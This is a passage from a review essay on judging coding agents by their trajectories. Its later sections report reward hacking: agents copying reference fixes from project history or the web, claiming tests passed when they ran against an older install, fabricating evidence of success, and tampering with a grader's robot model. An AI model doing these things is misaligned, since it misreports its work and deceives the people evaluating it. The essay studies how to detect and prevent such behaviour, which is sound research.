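| GPT-5.2-Codex | 19.4% | 64.6% | 56.1 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.2% | 59.9% | 54.7 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.3% | 45.9% | 58.3 | 6 | 5 |
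| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 42.9% | 59.2 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 34.9% | 63.4 | 8 | 3 |

Newer models have since replaced all eight, so these numbers don't show which agent to use now. Some are also odd. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex passed less often than the much older GPT-4.1, which may reflect how well each model worked with OpenHands more than how well it could program.

The kinds of lucky pass also differed between models. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal and unverified runs, GPT-4.1 produced all five cases of excessive exploration, and the two Codex models produced 26 of the 41 runs that AgentLens classed as incomplete. If these patterns are real, they are more useful than the ranking, because a team could use them to choose different remedies for different models. For instance, it could set its scaffold to require a test run before Opus 4.6 submits, or to stop GPT-4.1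 once the tests pass.

GPT-4o's rise from last place to third is the biggest change in the ranking. However, the average covers only the runs that passed, and GPT-4o failed almost two-thirds of the time. It might have scored well because it solved only the easy tasks, where a tidy run is more likely.

Sahoo and colleagues respond to this in an appendix. When they repeated the comparison on the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved at least once, the models ranked in the same order. Across all 47 tasks, they found no correlation between how often agents failed a task and the average score of its passing runs. This is a good answer to the worry about easy tasks, but it leaves open whether GPT-4o, on a given task, passes mainly on the attempts that happen to go smoothly.

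They also averaged the tier score over every attempt, including failures. GPT-4o then came fourth, just behind Opus 4.6, but it stayed third without the 10 points for passing, because its failed runs also scored fairly well. Its tidy process apparently reflects how it works on these tasks, and not just which runs they counted, though it still failed most of the tasks. These figures give no reason to prefer GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, which passed far more often and scored slightly higher when it did.

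Models could also score higher because their own runs are among the references. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the graphs without runs from the model being scored, seven of the eight averages fell, and the mean change was 2 points. GPT-4o still ranked third. Models do gain from their own runs, but too little to explain the main differences.

### Does a low score mean that the agent was lucky?

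Sahoo and colleagues chose the score's weights to measure how likely a run is to pass, whereas calling these passes lucky assumes that the score measures the quality of the work. On the pilot set, the cutoff that best separated passes from failures was 46.4, almost exactly the line below which a pass counts as lucky. A lucky pass is therefore roughly a pass that the score would have predicted to fail.

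The usual measure here is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen passing run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1.0. AgentLens reaches 0.766 on the main set. Sahoo and colleagues describe this as a sanity check and say the interesting cases are those where the score and the outcome disagree. Any imperfect predictor produces such disagreements, whether or not luck is involved. Some may well be runs that succeeded by accident and others will be scoring errors, but we can't tell from the AUROC how many there are of each.

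A simpler method predicts the outcome better, with an AUROC of 0.805. It compares a run with each passing run separately and keeps the best match, without merging the passing runs. Sahoo and colleagues argue that the merged graph needs fewer comparisons and can show where a run diverged. On a task from the astronomy library Astropy, the graph forks at step 8 into two valid solutions, and AgentLens could show that a run had edited a third file at that step. This would help someone reading the log, but it doesn't make the score a better measure of quality.

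Temporal profile has the largest weight of the four signals, 0.35, but it is the weakest of them on the main set, with an AUROC of 0.653 (coherence, the strongest, has 0.728). In the pilot, removing it hurt results more than removing any other signal, so it may add information that the others lack. However, it rewards agents for working in the same order as the references, and an agent can have a good reason to work in a different order, such as writing a failing test first.

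There is also a problem with the significance tests, or at least with how Sahoo and colleagues describe them. They report that no single signal significantly separates passes from failures, with a p-value of 0.603 for coherence. But with 1,136 passes and 679 failures, an AUROC of 0.728 would be highly significant. The p-values must come from a much smaller sample or a different calculation, so they are best ignored.

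A pooled AUROC can also mix differences between runs with differences between tasks. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a study of 9,374 trajectories by Mehtiyev and Assunção in which longer runs seemed more likely to fail, but the relationship reversed after accounting for task difficulty. Sahoo and colleagues checked the effect of task difficulty only on the scores of passing runs, so their check doesn't settle whether the AUROC of 0.766 has a similar problem. An AUROC calculated within each task and then averaged would be more convincing.

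Fifteen of the lucky passes, about one in eight, are in the "divergent but valid" group. In one of them, GPT-5.2-Codex worked on the documentation tool Sphinx. It read the relevant code, confirmed the bug with a script that reproduced it, made the fix and ran further checks. This is close to textbook practice, but the run scored 37 because it matched only 11.3% of the steps in the references.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and calculate that leaving the group out lowers the lucky rate from 10.7% to 9.4% without changing the models' ranking. But the count of 15 may be too low. The program fills this group last, so a valid but unusual run that also contained a loop or a blind retry would have gone into the brute-force group.

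The choice of reference runs matters more than most of the other settings. On one pilot task, Sahoo and colleagues built graphs from ten combinations of four passing runs, and the average AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 1.00 across the combinations. The number of references also matters. The AUROC was 0.749 with two runs, fell to 0.670 with four and rose to 0.777 with five. These figures aren't fully comparable, because AgentLens could score all 41 pilot samples with two references but only 31 with five.

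The headline figure has the same problem. For their later checks, Sahoo and colleagues drew a new set of references for each task, again with five runs per graph, but excluded the model they were scoring. The lucky rate was then 8.3% instead of 10.7%, although the agents' work had not changed. It is reasonable to say that about a tenth of passes in this dataset are lucky, but a verdict on a single run near the cutoff is not very reliable.

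The reference graphs can themselves contain lucky passes, since any passing run may go into one. At least one lucky pass was available on 30 of the 47 tasks. Removing lucky passes from the references raised the lucky rate from 8.3% to 9.2% and left the model ranking unchanged, so including them makes the standard slightly too lenient, if anything. The lucky rate stayed the same across the range of thresholds tested for matching two actions.

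None of these checks compares the score with an independent judgement of quality. The annotators agreed on whether a step was exploration or verification, but nobody asked them whether a run with a score of 35 was worse than one with a score of 75. Sahoo and colleagues do not show that patches from lucky passes cause more trouble after merging, or that training on them produces a weaker agent. They do describe the experiment that would test the second point: fine-tune one model on high-scoring passes and again on an equal number of randomly chosen passes, then compare the results on new tasks. (*Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) proposes a different score for choosing training runs, which belongs with the evidence on training.)

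The claim about luck could be tested without training anything. If an agent passed a task by luck, it should fail that task more often when it tries again. The 1,815 runs amount to nearly five attempts per model on each task, so a first test could compare Lucky and Solid passes by how often the same model's other attempts at the same task succeeded.

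## What do other measures of the steps detect?

AgentLens can score a run only if other runs have already passed the same task. Other researchers compare the steps with something else, such as the fix the project's developers made, the order of work set out in the agent's instructions, or a list of common faults. Another group read failed runs from start to finish to find the step where each went wrong.

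### Finding the right code

In *TRAJEVAL*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare each run with the reference patch, the fix that the project accepted. They treat the files and functions that this patch changes as the code the agent needed to find. They then look at which files the agent opened (search), which functions it saw (read) and which functions it changed (edit).

Each stage gets two numbers. Precision is the share of what the agent looked at or changed that was relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant code that the agent reached. If $\mathcal{H}^*$ is the set of functions that the reference patch changes and $\mathcal{H}_T$ is the set that the agent saw, the numbers for reading are

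$$P_{\text{read}} = \frac{|\mathcal{H}^* \cap \mathcal{H}_T|}{|\mathcal{H}_T|}, \qquad R_{\text{read}} = \frac{|\mathcal{H}^* \cap \mathcal{H}_T|}{|\mathcal{H}^*|}$$

Suppose fixing the page-count bug meant changing two functions, one that counts the pages and one that draws the page links. An agent reads ten functions, including both of those, but edits only the first. Its reading precision is 2/10, or 20%, but its reading recall is 2/2, or 100%, because it saw all the code it needed. Its editing precision is 1/1, or 100%, but its editing recall is 1/2, or 50%, because it made only half the fix.

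Kim and colleagues calculated these numbers for 16,758 runs by seven models in three scaffolds, on SWE-bench Verified and PolyBench, which covers four programming languages. Their best-known result is that agents examined about 22 times as many functions as necessary. This ratio ranged from 17 to 25 depending on the scaffold. It is the inverse of reading precision, which was between 4% and 6%.

A function counts as "necessary" here if the reference patch changed it. But fixing a bug usually requires reading other functions too. For example, an agent may have to read the code that calls a function to learn what that function should return.

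In a revised version of the paper, Kim and colleagues tried a broader standard, which added the functions that directly call the changed code or are directly called by it, along with their files. This standard covered about 12 files per task, while the patch usually changes one. The agents had typically opened eight or nine files, so their average recall for files fell from 0.76 to 0.29. The factor of 22 is therefore a poor measure of waste, since agents that read far too much by the narrow standard read too little by the broad one.

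Recall is a better predictor than precision of whether a run will pass. When Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict success, recall had much more weight than precision at every stage, and editing recall had the most. This makes sense because an agent that reads too much code costs more money but can still fix the fault, while one that never reaches the faulty function rarely will.

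They also report predicting each model's pass rate to within about two percentage points. They fitted the predictor on 60% of a model's runs and tested it on the other 40%, after splitting the runs so that both parts had the same pass rate. Copying the pass rate from the first part would have been almost exactly right without looking at any trajectories, so the result is little evidence that trajectories help predict pass rates.

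The measure is more useful for diagnosis. On one Django task that spans three files, GPT-5 found all the relevant files and functions but had an editing recall of only 0.33. Qwen3-32B opened none of the relevant files. Both runs failed the tests, but a developer would want to change different things about the two agents.

However, an agent can edit the right function and still get the fix wrong. According to the revised paper, stronger models usually failed this way. In 68% of GPT-5's failed runs with SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, the agent had edited at least half of the right functions. Precision and recall can't show what was wrong with those edits. They would also barely distinguish runs A and B, which change the same function, and would not detect run B's blind retry.

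Kim and colleagues found 914 of these failures across all seven models with SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, and compared the text of the edits with the reference patch. In 97 of the failures, an earlier edit had shared much of its text with the reference patch before the agent overwrote or damaged it. In five cases, the earlier edit matched the reference patch except for spacing and passed every test when they ran it separately. The final patches don't show that those agents had solved the task and then lost the solution.

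### Working in a sensible order

Graphectory, a tool by Liu and colleagues, turns a run into a graph without needing a reference patch. Each distinct action is a node. One kind of arrow shows the order of the actions, and another shows moves between a directory, the files in it and blocks of code within a file.

Graphectory also sorts actions into localization (L), patching (P) and validation (V) phases. As in AgentLens, an action's phase can depend on earlier actions. Creating a test file counts as localization if the agent hasn't yet changed the source code and as validation if it has, so writing a failing test first doesn't count as doing the phases out of order.

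Dropping consecutive repeats of a letter gives a short summary of the run. Run A becomes LPV, and run B becomes LPVLPVPV if opening the failure at step 4 counts as localization. SWE-agent's instructions tell the model to find the code (L), fix it (P) and test it (V), so the expected order is LPV. Graphectory reports a plan violation if the agent skips a phase or starts the phases in the wrong order, but not if it repeats them. It also reports shortcuts, such as L to V, and backtracks, such as V to P.

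Run B follows the plan but backtracks at steps 4 and 7. For each backtrack, Graphectory checks whether the action just before it failed and, if so, attributes the backtrack to poor reasoning or poor use of tools. Both of run B's backtracks follow a failed check, so Graphectory would treat opening the failure at step 4 the same way as the blind retry at step 7.

The analysis covered 4,000 runs from two scaffolds, each tested with four models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Successful runs almost always ended in validation, while failed runs often stopped during localization or patching. Failed runs also tended to be longer and contain more loops. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, whose successful and failed runs looked much alike on these measures.

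Liu and colleagues then inspected a sample of runs by hand, identified nine wasteful patterns, such as reopening the same file or undoing a successful edit, and searched for them in the remaining runs. In the worst case, Devstral-Small tried to edit one file 183 times before it reached the cost limit. But the patterns were also common in successful runs. Claude Sonnet 4 solved more tasks than the weaker models and also showed more of the search-related patterns.

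A simple count of wasteful patterns could therefore rank the best agent last. Some of Claude's extra searching was probably unnecessary, but some of it may be why it succeeded. In the manually inspected sample, none of the patterns that the tool had flagged during validation, such as repeated testing, were wasteful.

### A checklist of faults

*ProcBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026; later renamed ProcCtrlBench) looks for specific defects in a run instead of comparing it with a preferred route. It covers 11 types of defect in four categories, and several concern the agent's context, the text that the model can see at a given moment.

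| Category | Defects | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context management | Outdated material left in the context; oversized instructions; information loaded and discarded too quickly to be useful | 0.78–0.84 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.86–0.91 |
| Tool-use efficiency | Duplicate steps; circular sequences of calls; ineffective steps; overlong chains | 0.79–0.86 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.85–0.92 |
| Workflow architecture | "Wrapper workflow"; "context coupling" | 0.61–0.64 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.71–0.73 |
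| Tool ecosystem | Inconsistent tool interfaces; "weak tool" | 0.55–0.76 | 0.52–0.74 | 0.68–0.84 |

Here, unlike in TRAJEVAL, precision is the share of the system's flags that human annotators agreed with, and recall is the share of the defects annotators found that the system also caught. The system does well on defects that are visible in a few steps, such as duplicates, but badly on those that depend on the design of the whole workflow. Annotators disagreed with almost half of its "weak tool" flags.

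The figures come from 200 cases: 100 from SWE-bench Verified, 60 from Terminal-Bench and 40 from AndroidBench. Two people reviewed each case, and a third settled disagreements. He and colleagues used 80 of these cases to tune the detectors, so the table may somewhat overstate the detectors' performance.

A detector reports a defect only if its score passes a threshold and no exemption applies. For example, rerunning the same tests after a change doesn't count as a duplicate step, so run B could do its checks three times without being flagged. When He and colleagues removed the exemptions, the detectors raised more false alarms for duplicate steps and outdated context.

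They also convert the detector scores into probabilities, which reduced the average gap between the predicted risk and the actual defect rate from 0.227 to 0.138. If the system gives a group of runs a 70% risk of some defect, the share that have it could easily be 56% or 84%. That may be accurate enough to compare large groups of runs, but it is rough for judging a single run.

ProcBench also rates whether a person could follow the agent's work, interrupt it, correct it, reverse it and take back control. The tests don't measure any of these, though they would matter a lot to someone supervising an agent. When ProcBench combined everything into one score for 11 pairings of model and scaffold, the ranking mostly followed success rates and several systems in the middle were too close to separate, so the individual findings seem more useful than the combined score.

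### The step where a run fails

A list of defects doesn't show which one made the run fail. *Failure as a Process* looks for the fatal step in runs on Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out command-line tasks such as setting up a shared directory with the right permissions. The researchers collected 3,843 runs by seven models in three scaffolds, but analysed only 1,794 of them (1,184 failures and 610 successes) so that they could compare the systems on the same tasks.

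Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and two people checked them against the full log. They agreed closely with each other, though it probably helped that both started from the same draft. For each failed run, they marked up to three points:

- The decisive error is the mistake that led to the failure. Its median position was step 7.
- Lock-in is the point after which the agent never got back on track, typically around step 12.
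- The first visible sign of trouble, if there was one, typically came around step 16.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so most of the work came after the decisive error. The median gap between that error and lock-in was only one step. About 39% of runs locked in immediately, leaving no step for recovery, but 20% stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's repository at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent continued as if it had worked, building an entire website in the wrong directory. The annotators put lock-in at step 6, but the first error message appeared only at step 23, when Git reported that the directory was not a repository.

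Even then, the agent could presumably have moved its files. Lock-in means only that the agent did not recover, not that it couldn't have, a distinction the researchers also make. Restarting an agent several times from each step would give a better estimate of when it could no longer recover.

In 57.9% of the failures, the decisive error came from ignoring, forgetting or misreading information that was available to the agent. Another 32.8% came from a lack of knowledge or ability. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption, as GPT-5 did. These runs date from May 2025 onwards, and newer models may fail later or for other reasons.

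Mistakes alone didn't separate failed runs from successful ones, since 71% of the successful runs also contained at least one error. The runs differed more in whether the agents responded to signs of trouble. Agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. The comparison is a little unfair, because a response in a failed run counted only if it came before lock-in, which often left very little time.

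After lock-in, 82% of the failed runs continued without real progress. Trying to fix the wrong problem took the most steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence, usually at or after lock-in, so an agent's own report of success late in a run is weak evidence that it succeeded.

### Correcting an agent while it works

If the steps show trouble before the run ends, a program could warn the agent in time. Kim and colleagues tested this by sending SWE-agent a short message whenever it opened relevant code, and another when it had seen all the relevant files. Neither message named any code. GPT-5's pass rate rose by 4.6 points and Qwen3-Coder-480B's by 2.2, while costs fell by 20–31%.

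The program used the reference patch to determine what was relevant. The experiment shows that agents benefit from being told when they have found the right place, but a team can't use this version on real work because a new bug has no reference patch.

The revised paper also tries to identify relevant files without using the patch, by counting a file as relevant if at least three of six other models opened it while working on the same task. Only about half of the files chosen this way were in the reference patch. With messages based on these files, GPT-5 solved 39 tasks that it had failed before and failed 24 that it had solved, a net gain of 3.0 points that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Because so many results changed between runs, Qwen's earlier gain of about 11 tasks out of 500 also looks less certain, although Kim and colleagues report it as statistically significant. Running several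 other models first would probably also cost more than the messages save.

Liu and colleagues used Graphectory to monitor SWE-agent for plan violations, repeated cycles and long periods stuck in one phase. When the monitor detected a plan violation or a repeated cycle, it deleted the latest step and sent the agent a warning. When the agent had been stuck in one phase for a long time, the monitor kept the step and added advice. The checks took less than 10 milliseconds and did not require a known solution.

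They tested the monitor on 86 cases in which the same kinds of trouble had persisted when they reran the agent:

| Model | Cases | Resolved without monitor | Resolved with monitor | Average steps without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 38.1 → 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | 41.4 → 28.3 |
| Devstral-Small | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | 99.5 → 39.6 |

The gains of 6.9 to 23.5 points amount to about ten extra tasks in total, and the comparison favours the monitor. Without the monitor, a case counted as resolved only if the agent succeeded in every one of the two or three troubled runs, whereas with it, apparently only one run had to succeed. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 34% chance on each would succeed twice in a row only about 12% of the time. Attempts at the same task aren't independent, so the real distortion is smaller, but it could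 still account for much of the improvement. The drop in steps is more convincing, especially for Devstral-Small.

Rules like these detect loops easily, but false beliefs are much harder to detect. *Failure as a Process* gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of 600 runs and asked whether each had already locked in. Its yes answers were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements.

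Knowing the requirements helped the monitor most where the agent had ignored one of them, raising detection from 3% to 22%. It made little difference for problems with the environment, which tend to show up in the log. Even in the better setup, the monitor flagged fewer than one failure in ten before lock-in. It mostly recognised failures that had already happened, but this could still save money by stopping hopeless runs.

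### What each measure needs

These approaches suit different situations, mainly because of what they require:

| Approach | Needs a known solution? | Needs an LLM judge? | Can run during the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAJEVAL | Yes, a reference patch | No | Only if the fix is already known |
| Graphectory | No, but it needs an expected order of work | No | Yes |
| ProcBench | No, but it needs labelled runs for calibration | No | Possibly; the evidence is only exploratory |
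| Failure timing | No, but it needs the final result | Yes, with human review | No; a separate LLM monitor can, but misses most failures |

AgentLens and TRAJEVAL also treat valid but unusual approaches differently. AgentLens marks down a run that differs from its references, whereas TRAJEVAL ignores the order of the steps but penalises a fix in an unexpected place. Such fixes are uncommon on SWE-bench Verified. Among 334 tasks that at least two models solved, all the successful models changed exactly the same functions 93.3% of the time. Even so, 106 successful runs (8.6%) had an editing recall below 0.8, and some of these fixed the bug through entirely different code. Harder tasks, which few models solve, may allow more varied fixes.

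Graphectory accepts a fix anywhere in the code but flags steps taken out of the expected order, and its live monitor can delete them. ProcBench has no preferred route, so an unusual one should count against the agent only if it is long or repetitive. The annotators in the command-line study looked for decisive errors only in runs that failed, so a strange route to a correct result would not count against the agent. The live monitor has no access to the result, but it wrongly flagged only 2–3% of the early portions of successful runs.

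## Can the steps show whether a pass was earned?

An agent can pass a test without showing the ability the test was meant to measure. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) call this an unearned pass in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They work at Scale AI, which built SWE-Bench Pro, and they searched the steps of 3,810 passing runs for unearned passes.

Unearned passes are different from lucky ones. Suppose someone sets the page-count bug as a test but leaves the developers' own fix in the project's history, where the agent can read it. In an invented run D, the agent finds the function, finds the fix in the history, copies it and runs the checks. Its steps are E, E, I, V, the same sequence as run A, so its coherence is a perfect 1.0. A score for tidy work would therefore rank run D above run B, where the agent worked out its answer from the code and the checks but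 scored lower because of a blind retry.

Luo and colleagues point out that some of AgentLens's lucky passes, such as incomplete fixes that passed weak tests, would also count as unearned.

Run D may be fine in ordinary work, since a developer who finds that someone has already fixed a bug would be sensible to use the fix. Copying is a problem in a benchmark because people read the score as a measure of ability, and in training because it teaches the model to look for answers. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a training run at the AI company Poolside whose score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The model had found the reference solutions in the projects' history. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports the same behaviour in training and evaluation, along with models that recovered the answer from leftover copies of the code.

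### How much of a score can come from copying

Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, measured how often this happens in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026). An AI auditor read the problem statement and full trajectory for each of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, without being told whether the run had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the answer from the project's history.

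A secondhand account in gmagazine adds that 63% of the passing runs had retrieved the fix, and that the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access. If those figures are right, runs that retrieved the fix supplied about 55 points of the original score, but blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14. The agent could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the tasks in those runs without retrieving the fix. An unearned pass is therefore poor evidence of whether the agent could have solved the task itself.

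### How Scale AI judged the runs

Cursor's auditor only had to decide whether an agent had retrieved a known answer. Luo and colleagues also wanted to know whether the agent had knowingly cheated, and they used several judges to decide.

1. A program scans the run for warning signs, such as use of the project's history, contact with outside websites or access to files that affect grading. If the agent read the history, the program also compares what it saw with what it submitted.
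2. A language model reads the trajectory, the warnings, the grader's output and the submitted work. It labels the pass legitimate, unearned or an unearned violation. It judges every run, including those without warnings.
3. A second judge argues the opposite case. If the first label was "legitimate", this judge tries to establish a violation, without knowing the first verdict. If the first label was "unearned" or "violation", it tests whether the evidence holds up.
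4. If the two disagree, a different model decides. Disagreements changed the label in 7.9% of cases.

A pass counts as legitimate unless a judge finds evidence against it. The judge that reviews an accusation sees the first judge's reasoning, which might make the reviewing judge agree too easily.

A violation requires direct evidence of three things in the steps. First, the agent must have used a specific method to bypass the evaluation or misrepresent its work. Second, it must have chosen that method knowingly, unless the act is deceptive in itself. Third, the method must have affected the grade or the submitted answer, or been meant to. An unearned pass that fails any of these conditions is not a violation.

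In one violation, Claude Fable 5 had to write a test file for a web project, but it downloaded the project's own version of that file and submitted a copy. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 was working on the automation tool Ansible and saw that its change had made a test fail. It noticed that the tests passed when Python loaded an older, installed copy of Ansible, decided that this was good enough, and reported that all tests passed. Someone reading only the patch and the report could not tell that the passing tests had run on the older copy, but the steps show it.

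Other cases depend more on the judge's view of the task. One agent wrote all seven tests that a task requested, and they worked, but it put them in a new file instead of the one named in the grading criteria. Luo and colleagues count this pass as unearned but not as a violation. Another judge could reasonably call it earned and blame the task description.

Intent can also be hard to establish, especially if nobody told the agent what was off limits. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found in preliminary experiments that agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly forbade it. Some of the agents that copied a published fix in these audits may have treated it as an ordinary resource.

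### The rise and fall on SWE-Bench Pro

The 3,810 runs come from 29 cohorts, each consisting of one model's runs on one of five benchmarks. The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro:

| Model | Tasks passed / tried | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Violation rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66 / 70 | 49 | 12 | 24% (15–38%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 52 / 70 | 49 | 36 | 73% (60–84%) |
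| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 / 70 | 36 | 4 | 11% (4–25%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 / 104 | 104 | 2 | 2% (1–7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 / 104 | 104 | 71 | 68% (59–76%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 / 104 | 96 | 0 | 0% (0–4%) |

Fable 5.1's 11% and GPT-6 Astra's 0% aren't comparable, because the Anthropic and OpenAI models worked on different sets of tasks and in different scaffolds (Claude Code and SWE-agent). The tasks also aren't typical of the benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex could hardly have passed every task in an ordinary sample of SWE-Bench Pro, so the selection must have favoured tasks that the older models had passed.

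Each rate is the share of passed tasks in the comparison that had a violation. When a model stops copying, a task it can't solve honestly becomes a failure and is no longer counted. For example, one model might pass ten tasks, seven of them by copying. A successor that never copies would have a violation rate of 0% whether it passed all ten or only the three its predecessor solved honestly.

This happened with Fable 5.1, which passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5. Fable 5's passes on 12 of those 13 tasks were violations. Its violation rate was 73.5% across all the compared tasks it passed, but 66.7% on the 36 tasks that both models passed. The change in which tasks were passed therefore explains about 7 points of the 62-point fall in the violation rate, and the rest comes from differences between the two sets of runs on the same tasks.

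Measuring earned passes as a share of all tasks tried gives a clearer picture. Fable 5 passed 52 of its 70 tasks, but 39 of those passes involved a violation, so it earned only 13. Fable 5.1 passed only 36 but earned 32 of them. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the pass rate fell from 74% to 51%, while the rate of earned passes rose from 19% to 46%. GPT-6 Astra passed eight fewer tasks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but earned 92 passes, compared with 31 for Sol. Both new models would look worse than their predecessors if judged only by pass rate.

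Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because they did not control for differences in setup. Some cohorts may have had access to the projects' history or the internet when others did not. Most of the fall was in one category, the use of reference solutions and similar hidden answers. Across all five benchmarks, violations in this category fell from 33 to 7 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and from 84 to 1 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The new models may have stopped looking for answers, or someone may have removed the answers before the later runs. Running the old and new models in the same environment, with the answers still accessible, would show which explanation is right.

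The number of attempts also differed, with three per task for Opus 4.7 and one for each of the other five models. A task counts as a violation if any passing attempt was a violation, so Opus 4.7 had more chances to record one. The rise from 24% to 73% would probably have been larger with equal attempts.

The other four benchmarks had much lower rates, never above 13%. Fable 5's rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, for instance, was 1.5%. SWE-Bench Pro accounts for 138 of the 196 tasks with violations across the full cohorts. A figure such as 73% comes from a benchmark where the answers were easy to find, so it would be misleading to quote it as a model's general tendency to cheat.

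### Using the steps to repair a task

The steps also show how an agent got access to the answer, so the benchmark's maintainers can block that access. Luo and colleagues went through this process for three tasks. In the simplest, an agent had copied a fix from Ansible's version history. After they removed that history from the environment, replaying the original commands no longer retrieved the fix, and agents passed legitimately in new runs.

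The second task was to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot. Three models had each found an existing description online, in different places, so Luo and colleagues cut off all outside network access instead of blocking one address. Each model then had three new attempts, and only one attempt, by Fable 5, passed. The task was still possible without network access, but far harder than the earlier scores suggested.

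The third repair failed at first. It blocked the recorded route, and the replay found nothing, but a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven new attempts found it. A replay tests only the route an earlier agent used, so Luo and colleagues also require new runs, which they judge the same way as the originals. Adams and colleagues had a similar experience at Poolside, where removing the history exposed further reward hacking.

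### What the human check covers

These rates are only as reliable as the judges, and the check on them covered just 39 runs. Two of the paper's authors labelled each run independently. They agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 runs (87%), but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25.

Kappa can be this low when almost all the cases are of one kind. All the disagreements ran in the same direction, with one author always the harsher, and the published figures then fit only one split. Both authors called the pass unearned in 33 cases and legitimate in one, and they disagreed on the other five. (The 33 can't be the legitimate ones, because the authors agreed on only 31 labels when they also separated violations from other unearned passes.) Two people who labelled at random in those proportions would agree about 83% of the time. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement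 and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.8718 - 0.8284}{1 - 0.8284} \approx 0.25$$

The low kappa is therefore less alarming than it looks. But the check included only one pass that both people considered honest, so it provides almost no evidence of how often the system flags honest passes as unearned. Unearned passes were a minority in the audit as a whole, so the sample must have heavily overrepresented them. If it came mainly from runs that the system had already flagged, it can't show how many unearned passes the system missed either.

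The system matched the human label in all 31 cases where the two authors agreed on the full three-way label. With only 31 cases, the true error rate could still be around 10%, and these were the easier cases, since both authors had agreed on them.

### A judge that did worse than guessing

Another test seems to contradict the audit. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, gave a language model the task description, the agent's trajectory and the outcome, and asked whether the run contained reward hacking. The model was right only 36.4% of the time, missing 65% of the runs with reward hacking and flagging 62.5% of those without. Zheng and colleagues describe a sample of 40 runs, but these percentages give whole numbers of runs only if there were 40 of each kind.

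The choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference. Zheng and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 throughout their evaluation, and it was also the first judge in Scale AI's case studies. The two tests differed in almost everything else:

| | Scale AI's audit | BenchShield's trajectory-only test |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge saw | Steps, warnings from a scan, grader's output, submitted work | Task, steps, outcome |
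| Which runs it judged | Only runs that passed | Runs with and without reward hacking, including some that failed |
| Attempts to cheat that didn't affect the result | Not a violation unless meant to affect the grade; failed runs excluded | Count as reward hacking |
| How it settled doubtful cases | An opposing judge, then an arbiter | A majority of three trials |
| Result | Matched 31 of 31 agreed human labels | 36.4% accuracy |

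Zheng and colleagues conclude that a trajectory alone doesn't carry enough signal for reliable detection. But the judge was right only about 36% of the time on a balanced sample, where guessing would be right about half the time. Something in the steps was leading it to the wrong answer, and reversing all its answers would have raised its accuracy to about 64%.

Some of the judge's errors may come from how reward hacking is defined. In one of BenchShield's cases, an agent couldn't write to a protected output folder, so it used an unguarded service in the test environment to put its file there. The grader rejected the file and the agent scored zero. Zheng and colleagues count this as a violation because the agent tried to use a forbidden route. A judge that took reward hacking to mean getting undeserved credit wouldn't flag this run, and BenchShield would count that as an error. A judge could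 also easily make the opposite mistake if an agent starts to exploit something, gives up and then solves the task properly. Zheng and colleagues note that benchmarks disagree about such runs. They don't break down the judge's errors, so it isn't clear how many came from cases like these.

The cases also involved different kinds of cheating. Most of Scale AI's violations were looked-up answers, which are easy to recognise because the answer appears in the log and then again in the patch. Zheng and colleagues selected 456 of more than 31,000 public runs, choosing ones where people could settle whether reward hacking had occurred. They found it in 69% of these, but that figure is not an estimate of how common it is. Most of the 456 runs came from Terminal-Bench 3, where agents more often took control of something the grader relied on or satisfied a task's literal wording without doing what was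 intended. In one case, the agent only wrote its own file, but during grading the submitted program altered the grader's model of a robot so that almost any movement would pass.

The annotators could see from the trajectory what the agent had attempted. To settle labels like these, they also needed the grader's source code to see which attempts could affect the score, and the outcome records to see whether an attempt had done so. They could label some attempts only because those records had survived.

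The steps were still enough to judge the robot case. The final file was missing, but BenchShield's auditor reconstructed it from the agent's edits, including one that made the tampering work during grading. However, the auditor only had to decide whether this file met the task's stated purpose, which is a narrower question than the one the trajectory-only judge had to answer.

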